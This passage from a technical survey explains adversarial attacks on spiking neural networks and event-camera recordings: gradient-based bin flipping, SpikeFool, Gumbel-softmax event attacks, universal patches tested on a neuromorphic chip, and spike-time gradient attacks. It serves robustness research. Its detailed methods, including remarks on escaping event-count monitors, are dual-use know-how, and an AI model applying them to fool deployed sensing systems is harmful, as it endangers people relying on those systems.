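| Input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss gradient | −0.7 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of selection | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change if selected | −1 | −1 | none | none | none |

The converter always deletes the second spike and deletes the first with probability 0.5. The result is 1 0 0 0 0 half the time and 0 0 0 0 0 otherwise. Both inputs silence the neuron, but the second requires one more deletion than necessary.

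Blocking affects the attack on input B, 1 0 1 0 0, when the attacker wants the silent neuron to fire. The gradients at the first three steps are 0.35, 0.7 and 1.4, which give probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and all the signs are +1. Steps one and three already hold spikes, so the only legal change is to add a spike at step two. The converter adds this spike with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the input unchanged. The probability is only 0.5 because the gradients are scaled by the largest one, at step three, even though no spike can be added there. An attacker could avoid this by discarding illegal changes before scaling the gradients.

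Sampling limits how many bins the attack flips. On N-MNIST, as many as about 1,000 bins had a nonzero gradient, and sampling discarded more than 96% of them. In Liang and colleagues' tests, sampling made the change to the input smaller on all four datasets and raised the success rate of targeted attacks on most of them. The success rate probably rose because the gradient describes the effect of small changes around the current input, so it is less accurate when many bins are flipped together.

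### When the gradient is zero or the network stops responding

When every gradient is zero, the converter has no gradient information to use, so Liang and colleagues restart the attack with a random flipper, which flips each bin with the same small probability γ.

The recommended γ is 0.05. The N-MNIST grid used in the experiments has 34 × 34 pixels, two polarities and 15 time bins, which makes 34,680 bins in all, so the flipper changes about 1,734 of them each time. Because most bins in an event recording are empty, the flipper mainly adds spikes. A smaller γ changes fewer bins, but the flipper may need several rounds to restore the gradient. Untargeted attacks still succeeded almost every time with γ = 0.01, while targeted attacks did best at 0.05.

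The cross-entropy networks, on which random flips often failed, resisted targeted attacks in particular. These are the success rates of targeted attacks that used both the converter and the flipper:

| Dataset | Trained with squared error | Trained with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 99.4% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 86.4% | 83.0% |
| MNIST | 55.3% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 40.5% |

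The two N-MNIST networks were almost equally accurate on clean inputs. Untargeted attacks on the cross-entropy network succeeded for 90.1% of inputs, but attacks aimed at a particular wrong class seldom succeeded.

To find out why, Liang and colleagues counted the spikes in the last layer before the output during untargeted attacks on N-MNIST. The count fell steadily in the network trained with squared error, but rose and then leveled off in the one trained with cross-entropy. They suggest that the extra spikes create the "trap" region by pushing the class boundaries further apart.

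To fix this, they raise the firing threshold of that layer while computing the attack, so that fewer of its neurons fire. They then test the altered input on the original network, so the raised threshold can't be the cause of any misclassification. With this change, untargeted attacks succeeded almost every time on all four datasets, as did targeted attacks on the two image datasets. On the two event datasets, targeted success first rose with the threshold and then fell, probably because too few spikes reached the output layer. The cross-entropy networks' resistance therefore came at least partly from a weakness in the attack.

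### SpikeFool and a test on a chip

To change as few bins as possible, Büchel and colleagues started from SparseFool, an image attack that treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current input and looks for a way to cross it by changing few pixels. On input A, the neuron's potential exceeds the threshold by 0.05, and its slopes are 0.35 for the first spike and 0.7 for the second. The shortest step to the threshold lowers the first spike by 0.029 and the second by 0.057. A sparse attack lowers only the second spike, which has the larger slope, by 0.071. Real boundaries are curved, so the attack repeats the calculation until the network's answer changes.

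The adapted attack, SpikeFool, rounds the result to whole spikes at every iteration and keeps each bin at 0 or 1. It also enforces a minimum step size, because near a boundary the calculated step can be too small to make any neuron start or stop firing, and the attack then stops making progress. Without the minimum, SpikeFool succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST recordings.

Büchel and colleagues compared SpikeFool with their own implementation of the attack by Liang and colleagues. They used 60 time bins for each N-MNIST recording and 20 for each 200-millisecond slice of a gesture.

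| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median bins changed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool | 99.5% | 256 | 24.9 s |
| N-MNIST | Liang and colleagues | 100% | 865 | 0.7 s |
| DVS-Gesture | SpikeFool | 99.9% | 200 | 2.4 s |
| DVS-Gesture | Liang and colleagues | 99.8% | 1,346 | 0.5 s |

On N-MNIST, SpikeFool changes less than a third as many bins but takes 36 times as long. A stricter sparsity setting reduced the median number of changed bins on gestures to 116, with a success rate of 97.6%.

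SpikeFool tends to add spikes near the start of a recording, especially on N-MNIST. Büchel and colleagues attribute this to their network's non-leaky neurons, in which an early spike can still contribute to firing much later. In the leaky example neuron, a spike loses 94% of its effect after four steps, so the same attack might spread its spikes more evenly over time in a leaky network.

Büchel and colleagues also tested SpikeFool on Speck2b, a neuromorphic chip with 327,000 neurons. The chip has no time steps and processes each event as it arrives, so they had to convert attacks computed on a grid back into lists of timestamped events. They compared the original and attacked grids and inserted an event into the original list for every added spike. They ignored deletions, which were rare.

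The chip misclassified 88.1% of 777 attacked gesture recordings, compared with 93.3% in simulation. The successful attacks on the chip added a median of 903 spikes, an increase of 9.3%. This is far more than the 200 changed bins in the earlier test, partly because the chip needs a finer time resolution. Büchel and colleagues therefore used bins of 2 milliseconds instead of 10. The chip also stores weights with only 8 bits, can process events in a slightly different order and drops some when too many arrive at once. The attack still worked despite these differences, which the attacker had not modelled.

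### Changing the timestamped events themselves

Turning grid changes back into events was fairly easy in this test because each bin covered a fixed stretch of time. The attacker fills an empty bin by inserting an event anywhere inside it and empties a bin by deleting every event in it, so one flip can require several deletions.

Finding events that produce a desired grid is harder when the frames don't cover fixed times. Some pipelines put the same number of events into every frame, with any remainder in the last. Suppose six events fill three frames as ab, cd and ef. If the attacker inserts a new event n after a, all three frames change, becoming an, bc and def. Other pipelines weight events by their age or pass them through a trained network, and it may be difficult to find any events that produce the desired grid. A finished product may also build the grid internally and accept only raw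 events.

Yao, Zhao and Gu (2024) attacked the events directly in *Exploring Vulnerabilities in Spiking Neural Networks*. For each candidate position (a pixel at a particular time), their method chooses between an OFF event (−1), no event (0) and an ON event (+1). Each option j has a score α_j. The attack adds random noise g_j from a Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the option with the highest total, so it selects option j with probability exp(α_j) / Σ exp(α_l).

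Picking the highest total has no useful derivative, so the backward pass uses a smooth version, the Gumbel-softmax:

p_j = exp((α_j + g_j)/κ) / Σ exp((α_l + g_l)/κ)

The temperature κ controls how close the smooth values are to a definite choice. The network always receives whole events in the forward pass, and a straight-through estimator carries the gradient back to the scores, much as it does for rate encoding. The attack averages the gradient over 40 draws, updates the scores, and stops as soon as one draw produces the attacker's target label.

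With microsecond timestamps, a recording has far too many possible event positions to try them all. Yao and colleagues therefore consider only the positions of events in the original recording and in a second recording from the target class. The positions from the second recording start with "no event" as the most likely option.

They compared this attack with FGSM, which they also allowed to use the extra positions, and with a version that feeds fractional events to the network. The success rates are for targeted attacks on a 34-layer spiking ResNet:

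| Dataset | FGSM | Gumbel-softmax, whole events | Gumbel-softmax, fractional events |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-DVS | 19.7% | 72.2% | 97.0% |
| DVS-Gesture | 15.6% | 86.7% | 100% |
| N-MNIST | 11.2% | 53.1% | 100% |

On N-MNIST, requiring whole events nearly halves the attack success rate. Without this requirement, an evaluator would report attacks that no event camera could produce.

The successful attacks make large changes to the input. Yao and colleagues report a change of 15 to 19% in the number of events, but this appears to be a net figure, in which additions and deletions cancel out. On CIFAR10-DVS, the attack changed an average of about 195,000 positions in recordings that originally contained about 202,000 events.

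The starting scores probably cause much of this. The current option starts with a score of 1 and the other two with 0, so a random draw has only a 58% chance of keeping an event unchanged, a 21% chance of deleting it, and a 21% chance of reversing its polarity. When Yao and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR10-DVS without any extra positions, the number of events changed by 21%, which is what the starting scores alone would produce.

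The attack also depends on the extra positions. On CIFAR10-DVS, targeted success was 8.2% without them, 21 to 25% when they came from events of other classes, and 72.2% when they came from the target class. The attack therefore works partly by blending in a real recording of the target class. At the start, each added position has a 42% chance of producing an event, so the result may contain a visible trace of the second object or gesture, and a person might consider either label correct.

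Other researchers have continued to work on raw events. Du, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies*, studied attacks on networks whose operators can shorten the input latency to save energy. *Generating Adversarial Events* (2026) argues that the non-differentiable conversion of events into other formats has held this research back, and instead treats the events as a point cloud.

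### Adding flips and then pruning them

Lun and colleagues returned to binary grids with their sparse dynamic attack. It discards illegal and harmful flips before ranking the rest, so it avoids the converter's problem on input B. It then selects the ten bins with the largest gradients in the first round, twenty in the second, and so on.

Because the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of a whole flip, the attack tries each selected flip separately, by running the network and calculating the finite difference

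[L(x with bin i flipped) − L(x)] / (change in bin i)

It keeps only the flips that help, applies them together, and starts another round if the network still gives the right answer. Ten rounds need 550 of these extra runs, but many can run in parallel. The test filters out flips that only looked useful, but it can't recover useful flips that the gradient failed to identify, such as the extra spike at step four of input B.

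Once the network misclassifies the input, the attack undoes unnecessary flips. For example, if it had deleted both spikes of input A, it could restore one of them and the neuron would still be silent. The attack sorts the flips by the size of their finite differences, then uses a binary search to find how many of the weakest it can undo before the network classifies the input correctly again. For 1,000 flips, the search takes about ten runs of the network instead of up to 1,000.

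The binary search assumes that once undoing flips makes the attack fail, undoing more will not make it succeed again. This may not hold for a spiking network, and later flips can also make an earlier one unnecessary. The number of flips left after pruning is therefore an upper bound on the minimum needed.

Lun and colleagues compared four attacks on 100 correctly classified recordings from each dataset, with ten time bins and no limit on the number of flips. Each cell gives the success rate and the median number of changed bins.

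| Attack | N-MNIST | DVS-Gesture | CIFAR10-DVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 91%, 1,162 | 100%, 7,587 | 100%, 2,191 |
| SpikeFool | 97%, 356 | 69%, 1,908 | 100%, 491 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 91%, 2,905 | 71%, 8,522 | 65%, 8,741 |
| Sparse dynamic attack | 100%, 171 | 100%, 770 | 100%, 303 |

The sparse dynamic attack changes the fewest bins on all three datasets. Results for the older attacks depend heavily on the network and the recordings. In its original tests, SpikeFool succeeded on 99.9% of gesture slices with a median of 200 changes, but in this comparison it succeeded on only 69%, with a median of 1,908. The Gumbel-softmax attack needs the most changes, which is consistent with its behaviour on raw events.

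With a limit of 800 changed bins, or 0.24% of the grid, the sparse dynamic attack succeeded on 82% of the CIFAR10-DVS recordings. It used PDSG, the surrogate whose width depends on the spread of potentials. With the surrogate used in training, it succeeded on 78%, compared with 70% for SpikeFool. These differences are fairly small for a sample of 100 recordings.

Adding the parts of the attack one at a time shows what each contributes on CIFAR10-DVS:

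| Version | Success within 800 flips | Median flips |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients only | 69% | 450 |
| With a loss that avoids vanishing gradients | 72% | 450 |
| With finite differences | 75% | 390 |
| With pruning | 78% | 352 |
| With PDSG | 82% | 303 |

Flipping the legal bins with the largest gradients achieves most of the attack's effect. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a network can be fooled within a large flip budget could start with this step and add the slower ones when the exact number of flips matters.

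Another attack from 2025 works on one-millisecond bins and succeeded on every correctly classified recording of N-MNIST, DVS-Gesture and a set of spoken digits. A gesture recording has 47.5 million bins at this resolution, and the attack changed about 855 of them on average. That is slightly more than the limit of 800 for CIFAR10-DVS, although it is only 0.0018% of the bins and the CIFAR10-DVS limit is 0.24%. Narrower bins make any attack look smaller as a percentage, because they mostly add empty bins to the total. The number of changed events, given alongside the number in the original recording, is easier to interpret than a percentage of bins.

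### One set of spikes for many recordings

The attacks above compute new changes for every recording, which is impractical against a live camera. A universal perturbation is a fixed set of spikes that the attacker prepares in advance and adds to whatever the camera records.

Büchel and colleagues made such perturbations for gestures as patches. For each target label, they ran PGD on one training recording after another, placing the patch at random each time, until the network gave the target label with enough confidence. They then placed the patches at random within the area of the gesture in test recordings. To see how much the exact pattern mattered, they also tried random patches of the same size, in which each pixel had a 50% chance of a spike at every time step.

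| Target label | Computed patch, simulation | Computed patch, chip | Random patch, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right hand wave | 99.0% | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| Left hand wave | 89.8% | 94.1% | 77.0% |
| Hand clap | 90.3% | 94.0% | 18.8% |
| Air drums | 79.1% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Left hand clockwise | 49.7% | 35.9% | 3.6% |
| Arm roll | 63.6% | 5.0% | 0% |

Random patches produce the label "right hand wave" 80.7% of the time, so the computed patch's 99% success rate for that label is weaker evidence that the computed pattern matters than the results for "hand clap" and "air drums". Across all 11 labels, the computed patches succeeded 77% of the time in simulation and 68% on the chip, while the random ones succeeded 19% of the time in simulation.

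The patch for "arm roll" mostly failed on the chip because it began with a burst of more events than the chip could process. An attacker could limit the number of events in the burst to avoid this. A patch's effect also depends on its location. When Büchel and colleagues moved a patch far from where its gesture usually appears, the network mostly predicted the gesture that normally appears at the new location.

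These tests inserted the patches into the data without putting a real device in front of the camera. *Can invisible physical events easily fool spiking neural networks?* addresses this limitation with light pulses designed to disturb the timing of the sensor's events.

A universal attack from 2025 adds one fixed spike pattern to every input, without confining it to a patch. To build the pattern, it sums the input gradients over one pass through the dataset, so that positions with consistently large gradients stand out. It then converts the totals into spike probabilities with a Gumbel-softmax and rounds them. Adding the pattern made the network misclassify 81.7% of N-MNIST recordings, 87.7% of gestures and 78.4% of spoken digits. These rates count any wrong label, so they are not comparable with the patches' success rates, which count only a particular target label. For spoken digits, an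 attacker could in principle turn the pattern into sound and play it near the microphone.

The pattern changes 0.45% of the bins on N-MNIST, which amounts to about 3,100 spikes. According to Yao and colleagues, an N-MNIST recording contains about 3,900 events, so the attack increases the number of spikes by roughly 80%. On gestures, it changes about 37,500 bins, equal to 12% of the roughly 319,000 events in the original recording. A monitor that counts events would have a good chance of detecting the attack on N-MNIST and a smaller chance on gestures, where recordings vary much more in length and activity.

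## Computing gradients with respect to exact spike times

The gradients used so far measure how the loss changes when an input value changes slightly at a fixed time step. If a network runs in continuous time and encodes information in when each neuron first fires, the attacker can instead compute how the loss changes when an input spike arrives slightly later. A small delay to an input spike usually causes a small shift in the output spike's timing. That shift has an ordinary derivative, so the attacker needs no surrogate. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) describes spike-time gradients as a complement to surrogates.

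### Differentiating the threshold crossing

A neuron fires at the time t_out when its potential V reaches the threshold. Suppose that delaying an input spike lowers the potential at that moment by a small amount. The potential is still rising, so it reaches the threshold a little later, and the extra time is the shortfall divided by the slope of the potential:

dt_out/dt_in = −(∂V/∂t_in) / (∂V/∂t)

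Both derivatives on the right are evaluated at t_out. This is implicit differentiation, which gives the derivative of t_out without a formula for t_out.

Bohte, Kok and La Poutré (2002), in *Error-backpropagation in temporally encoded networks of spiking neurons*, used this idea to train networks in which each neuron fires at most once. Their algorithm, SpikeProp, treats the potential near the threshold as a straight line and passes the resulting derivatives back from layer to layer. One test network had two inputs that could each spike at 0 or 6 milliseconds. It learned within 250 training cycles to fire at 10 milliseconds if the inputs differed and at 16 if they matched. SpikeProp uses the derivatives to adjust the weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and follows the same chain of derivatives one step further, to the input times.

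### A neuron with an exact formula

For one type of neuron, the output time has a simple formula. Mostafa (2016), in *Supervised learning based on temporal coding in spiking neural networks*, used non-leaky neurons with exponential synapses. Each input spike starts a current of size w_i that decays exponentially, and the potential adds up all the current without losing any. With time in units of the decay constant and a threshold of 1, the potential is

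V(t) = Σ w_i · (1 − exp(−(t − t_i)))

where the sum covers the spikes that have arrived by time t. Setting V to 1 and solving for the time gives

exp(t_out) = Σ w_i · exp(t_i) / (Σ w_i − 1)

Only spikes that arrive before the output count in these sums, and their total weight must exceed 1 for the neuron to fire. Differentiating gives the sensitivity of the output time to each input time:

dt_out/dt_i = w_i · exp(t_i) / Σ w_k · exp(t_k)

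Suppose two inputs with weights 1.5 and 1.0 spike at times 0 and 0.2. Then exp(t_out) = (1.5 + 1.221)/1.5 = 1.814, so the neuron fires at 0.596. The sensitivities are 1.5/2.721 = 0.551 for the first input and 1.221/2.721 = 0.449 for the second. Delaying the second input by 0.1 should delay the output by 0.045. The new output time from the formula is 0.642, an actual delay of 0.046.

The two sensitivities add up to 1 because delaying every input by the same amount delays the output by that amount. When all the weights are positive, delaying an input also never makes the output earlier. Together, these properties mean that if no input moves by more than ε, the output can't move by more than ε either. The same holds for a whole network of such neurons, so if the correct output neuron fires first by a margin of more than 2ε, no attack that moves each input by at most ε can change the predicted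 class. Trained networks normally contain negative weights, so this guarantee seldom applies in practice.

### FGSM on spike times

With a gradient for each input time, FGSM becomes

t′ = clip(t + ε · sign(∂L/∂t), 0, T)

where ε is now the largest allowed shift and clipping keeps every spike within the time window from 0 to T. A spike already at time 0 can only move later.

The loss also has to depend on spike times. Göltz, Kriener and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and energy-efficient neuromorphic deep learning with first-spike times*, trained networks whose answer is the class of the output neuron that fires first, with the loss

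L = log Σ_n exp(−(t_n − t_c)/s)

Here t_n is the first spike time of output neuron n, t_c is the time for the correct class, and s is a scale. The loss grows when the correct neuron fires later or a wrong one fires earlier.

As an example, let the neuron with weights 1.5 and 1.0 stand for the correct class, and let a second neuron with weights 0.8 and 1.7 stand for the wrong one. Both receive the same two inputs. The wrong neuron has sensitivities of 0.278 and 0.722, so it depends more on the second input. Delaying the first input therefore slows the correct neuron more than the wrong one, and advancing the second input speeds up the wrong neuron more. FGSM does both:

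| | First input | Second input | Correct neuron fires | Wrong neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.20 | 0.596 | 0.651 |
| After FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.622 | 0.594 |

The wrong neuron now fires first, so the network misclassifies the input even though the attack neither added nor deleted a spike. Delaying both inputs equally would not have changed which neuron fired first, because both output spikes would have shifted by the same amount.

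Mostafa's training code works with z = exp(t) instead of t because the relation between input and output is then linear, as long as the same input spikes arrive before the output spike. The change of variable doesn't affect the signs of the gradient, but adding ε to every z shifts early spikes more than late ones. To delay every spike by 0.1, the attacker has to multiply each z by exp(0.1), or about 1.105.

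Because time is continuous here, every spike with a nonzero gradient can move by the full ε. But when latency encoding uses discrete time steps, rounding cancels many of the shifts that a pixel attack would cause.

### Leaky neurons and larger networks

Leaky neurons are harder to handle because V(t_out) = threshold usually can't be solved for t_out in closed form. Göltz and colleagues found closed-form solutions for particular ratios of the membrane time constant to the synaptic time constant, including 1 and 2. They trained a network with 350 hidden neurons to 97.1% accuracy on MNIST and a smaller one to 96.9% on BrainScaleS-2, a chip whose analog circuits imitate leaky neurons.

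Göltz and colleagues' derivatives use the output time that the chip produced, not only the time that theory predicts. In simulation, this made training robust to neurons whose time constants differed from the assumed ones. The same property could help an attacker, who would need only the weights and the recorded spike times, not the membrane potentials inside the chip. Göltz and colleagues used the derivatives only for training.

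*Event-Based Backpropagation can compute Exact Gradients for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wunderlich and Pehle, 2020) introduced EventProp, an algorithm that removes the need for a closed formula. EventProp first simulates the network and records its spikes. It then runs a second system backwards in time, with two error variables per neuron, λ_V for the potential and λ_I for the input current. Both change smoothly between spikes, and λ_V jumps at each time its neuron fired in the forward run. The method works for recurrent and multilayer networks, and for losses that depend on spike times or potentials. In a test with two neurons, its gradients matched finite-difference estimates to within a relative error of 10⁻⁷.

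EventProp returns gradients for the weights, but the backward run also contains what an attacker needs. For an input spike at time t_i,

∂L/∂t_i = Σ_j w_ji · (λ_V − λ_I)_j

where the sum covers the neurons j that receive the spike and the error variables take their values at t_i. If the loss depends only on spike times, the algorithm has to store information only at spikes. Surrogate methods typically store the state of every neuron at every time step.

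### Small shifts with large effects

Negative weights remove the limit on how far an output can move. Suppose a non-leaky neuron receives a spike of weight 2 at time 0 and an inhibitory spike of weight −0.8 at time 0.2. It fires at 1.632, and the sensitivities of its firing time to the two input times are 1.96 and −0.96. These still add up to 1, but delaying the first spike by 0.1 should delay the output by almost 0.2. If the attacker also advances the inhibitory spike by 0.1, the predicted delay is 0.29 and the actual delay is 0.26. Shifts can grow like this at every layer.

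In a leaky neuron, this can happen even when both weights are positive. Each input's effect on the potential rises and then fades. With the response curve from SpikeProp, t · exp(1 − t), the effect peaks one time constant after the input arrives. Suppose two inputs each have a weight of 0.6, so that neither can reach the threshold of 1 alone. The first arrives at time 0, and the table shows what happens as the second arrives later.

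| Gap | Peak potential (ignoring the reset) | Output time | Sensitivity to first input | Sensitivity to second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.164 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 1.074 | 1.40 | −0.32 | 1.32 |
| 1.3 | 1.009 | 1.90 | −1.53 | 2.53 |
| 1.33 | 1.002 | 1.99 | −3.33 | 4.33 |
| 1.339 | 1.00003 | 2.05 | about −27 | about 28 |
| 1.35 | 0.998 | no spike | none | none |

When the gap is 1.0 or more, the first input's effect is fading by the time the neuron fires, so delaying that input makes the output earlier. The derivative that Göltz and colleagues give for equal time constants changes sign at the same point, when an input precedes the output by one time constant. This may be why SpikeProp learned most reliably when the time constant was somewhat longer than the interval over which the inputs could vary.

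When the potential barely reaches the threshold, its slope there approaches zero. This slope is the denominator in the derivative, so the sensitivities grow without limit. Mostafa also encountered very large gradients in training, when the total weight was close to 1, and rescaled them. Rescaling doesn't help FGSM, which uses only the signs. When several neurons contribute to the gradient of one input, a neuron with a sensitivity of 28 can outweigh twenty others with a sensitivity of 1, even though the value of 28 holds only for tiny shifts. The attack may then move the input in the wrong direction.

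### Spikes that appear or vanish

With a gap of 1.3, the neuron in the table fires at 1.90. If the attacker delays the second input by 0.05, the sensitivity of 2.53 predicts that the spike will be delayed by 0.13, to about 2.03. But the gap is now 1.35, the potential peaks at 0.998, and the neuron never fires. The derivative describes how an existing spike moves and does not show that the spike is about to vanish.

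The problem is worse for an attacker who wants the silent neuron to fire, because at a gap of 1.35 there is no output time to differentiate, even though moving the second input 0.05 earlier would produce a spike. Mostafa, like Göltz and colleagues, sets the spike time of a silent neuron to infinity, which provides no useful gradient. SpikeProp has the same weakness in training, as Bohte and colleagues acknowledge. If a neuron stops firing for every input, the algorithm cannot make it fire again.

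A spike's gradient can also be exactly zero even when a small shift in its timing would silence the neuron. Consider a non-leaky neuron that receives a spike of weight 1.5 at time 0 and fires at 1.099. An inhibitory spike of weight −0.8 arrives at 1.15, too late to affect the output, so its gradient is zero and FGSM leaves it where it is. If it arrived 0.1 earlier, at 1.05, the potential would not yet have reached the threshold, the total weight would drop to 0.7, and the neuron would never fire. Mostafa describes this case and shows that the output time changes continuously when an input spike crosses it, as long as the total weight stays above 1.

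Wunderlich and Pehle prove that the gradient exists for almost all weights, because spikes appear or disappear only on a negligibly small set of them. This is enough to calculate a gradient at the original input, but it is less useful to an attacker, who moves the input by a finite distance and can easily cross a point where a spike appears or disappears.

Changing the neuron model can avoid these jumps. *Smooth Exact Gradient Descent Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Klos and Memmesheimer, 2023) uses quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons, whose potential accelerates once it is high enough and reaches infinity in finite time, and places the threshold at infinity. The potential rises so steeply at firing that a small change in the input can only shift the spike in time. Spikes appear or vanish only at the end of the trial, when they can't affect anything else.

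This still leaves silent neurons without a gradient, so Klos and Memmesheimer let each neuron continue after the trial under an added drive until it fires. These "pseudospikes" don't affect the ordinary spikes, but their times supply a gradient that can move the pseudospikes into the trial. A network that started with almost no spikes reached 97.3% accuracy on MNIST. Robustness tests on such a network should be easier to trust, since the gradient would miss fewer changes. However, an attacker can't substitute quadratic neurons for the leaky ones in an existing network, because that would change the network under attack.

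In leaky networks, the exact gradient gives the true effect of slightly shifting an existing spike, but it carries no information through silent neurons. A surrogate gradient is approximate, though it can carry information through a silent neuron whose potential comes close to the threshold. An evaluator could run an attack with each gradient and keep whichever succeeds.

### Surrogate gradients can also learn timing

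A 2025 study by Yu, Sun and Goodman provides evidence that surrogate gradients carry useful information about timing, even though they describe changes in value at fixed steps. The researchers first built two artificial tasks to separate different kinds of timing information, then trained networks on spoken digits with equal spike counts.

In the first task, ten input lines carried pairs of spikes, and the class depended partly on the interval within each pair. A network trained with a surrogate gradient reached about 95% accuracy. Yu, Sun and Goodman then replaced a growing share of the spikes with the same number at random times, and accuracy fell to about 75%, the level achievable from firing rates alone. Replacing half the spikes leaves only about a quarter of the pairs intact, so the intervals quickly lose their information about the class.

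In the second task, the class depended on which two of three groups of neurons fired together. The network was almost perfect when the groups were clearly synchronised, and its accuracy fell to chance (33.3%) when they were not. Training used the surrogate 1/(100·|x| + 1)², which drops to less than 1% of its peak 0.1 away from the threshold. Even this narrow surrogate passed enough information for the network to learn both kinds of timing.

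They also repeated the equal-count test on spoken commands, where chance accuracy is 2.8%. A network with learned delays reached 32.6%, compared with 14.7% for one without them. These accuracies are low, partly because equalising the counts also discards many spikes and much of their timing.

In the jitter tests, the digit networks lost more accuracy when all the spikes on a line shared a random shift than when the shifts were independent. FGSM can produce such shared shifts because it moves every spike on a line in the same direction when their gradients have the same sign. Random deletion reduced accuracy the most. At high deletion rates, accuracy on the original digits fell below that of a network using only spike counts, and accuracy on the equal-count digits approached chance. These tests used random changes, so they did not measure how little an attacker would have to change.

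Successful training doesn't guarantee that a gradient will find a harmful shift in a particular recording. In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, Dikmen (2026) checked this by brute force on a spoken-command network with 86.1% accuracy. For each of 100 recordings, Dikmen tried every possible move of one event to a neighbouring 5-millisecond bin on the same line, 725,070 moves in all.

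The network initially classified 84 of the recordings correctly, but a single move could make it misclassify 13 of them. Random moves would have hidden this because they also corrected some mistakes, raising accuracy on average from 84.00% to 84.54%. Five recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful moves.

A search that ranked moves by surrogate gradient missed some of the 13 vulnerable recordings when the number of tests was limited. To find them all, it had to test 73% of the possible moves around the correctly classified recordings. The surrogate gradient is therefore a poor guide to the rarest harmful moves, at least for this network and for moves of a full bin. An exact spike-time gradient might rank them differently, but this network runs on a time grid, so it has no such gradient.

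### Few attacks target exact spike times

Researchers have rarely attacked exact spike times directly. Dikmen (October 2026) identifies the closest earlier work as the retiming attack by Yu and colleagues, which uses a surrogate to move events between time bins. The methods for computing exact gradients come from research on training, much of which used small networks and simple tasks such as MNIST. Most attack research uses deep networks that run in time steps, where exact spike-time derivatives do not exist. This mismatch is probably a large part of why direct attacks on exact spike times are rare.

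The closest robustness tests attack images that a first-spike network classifies. In *Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Based on Time-to-First-Spike Encoding...*, Nomura, Sakemi and colleagues (2022) trained such networks with backpropagation and compared them with a conventional network. The spiking networks withstood adversarial images better when training included a suitable temporal penalty, a term in the loss that influences when neurons fire. First-spike encoding alone therefore does not ensure this advantage.

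A temporal penalty could make a network more robust in two ways. It might increase the time between the first output spike and the next, so that an attack has to shift them further. It might also change which neurons fire, and therefore the attacker's gradient. If the attack uses exact derivatives, no gradient passes through silent neurons, and the network can look robust for that reason alone. Trying a surrogate gradient on the same images, or testing small shifts directly, would help distinguish the two effects.

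*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* compared two output rules for networks whose neurons fire at random, with probabilities that depend on their membrane potentials. One rule classifies an input by the first output neuron to fire, and the other by the output neuron that fires most. The first-to-fire rule was more resistant to attacks that added or flipped input spikes but more vulnerable to attacks that removed them, since a few deletions can stop the correct neuron from firing at all.

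For a small network, an evaluator can avoid gradients. *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (2024) uses temporal encoding to speed up proving whether any allowed change alters the answer. Dikmen describes one of its methods as a direct search through a finite set of time shifts, which can stop at the first shift that changes the class. Such a search also finds changes that make spikes appear or vanish, but the number of combinations grows very quickly when many spikes can move at once.

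## Moving spikes in time while keeping their number

Networks that run on a time grid have no exact spike-time derivatives, but an attacker can still use the ordinary input gradient to estimate the effect of moving a spike. A move from bin s to bin t removes the spike at s and adds it at t. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to the input bins, the output changes by about

g[t] − g[s]

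On input A, 1 1 0 0 0, the gradient of the example neuron's spike count was 0.7, 1.4, 0, 0, 0. Moving the second spike one bin later scores 0 − 1.4 = −1.4, and the neuron falls silent on the resulting input, 1 0 1 0 0. Moving the first spike to bin three scores −0.7, but the neuron still fires on 0 1 1 0 0 because the two spikes are still adjacent. The rule doesn't account for this because it evaluates each end of the move separately. It also gives −1.4 for moving the second spike to bin four or five, so an attacker can't use the score to find the shortest move.

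Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026) use the rule almost directly in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property*. Their attack, Null, applies it to the loss gradient, makes the highest-scoring moves and occasionally recalculates the gradient. They divided each DVS-Gesture recording into 160 bins and allowed moves only within fixed windows of eight bins. With three gradient calculations and at most 10% of the events moved, Null succeeded on 81.6% of recordings against a convolutional spiking network. Moving randomly chosen events by similar distances caused misclassification in only 0.6% of recordings, so the damage depends on which events move and in which direction.

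An earlier attack works on the timestamps themselves. Lee and Myung (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data*, apply PGD to each event's time:

t ← Π( t + α/(B·f) · sign(∂L/∂t) )

Here B is the number of time bins and f is the relative frequency of the camera's repeated motion, so finer bins or faster motion make the steps smaller. The attack targeted a conventional ResNet-34. A small learned function turns each timestamp into grid values that vary smoothly with time, so ∂L/∂t exists. On N-Caltech101, a set of event recordings of photographs, the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time with three steps and a maximum shift of one bin out of ten. It succeeded 41.6% of the time when it had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label.

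Larger shifts did not always help. Raising the shift limit from 10% to 25% of the recording lowered the untargeted attack's success rate to 90.7%. Lee and Myung explain that the camera repeats its movement, so a large shift can carry an event to a time bin that contains the same information.

### Projected-in-the-loop optimisation

Most spiking networks receive events in bins with hard edges, so a small change to a timestamp usually leaves the event in the same bin. Each move also limits the others, because they share the free bins and a single budget. Yu and colleagues handle both problems by assigning probabilities to each spike's possible destinations and optimising them with gradients. They call the method projected-in-the-loop (PIL) optimisation.

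For a spike at bin s on line j, each possible shift u has a score φ, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π[s,j,u] = exp(φ[s,j,u]/κ) / Σ_v exp(φ[s,j,v]/κ)

As in the Gumbel-softmax attack, κ is a temperature. If the budget limits each spike to a shift of at most ε, the options run from −ε to ε. If the budget limits the total shift or the number of moved spikes, every bin in the recording is an option.

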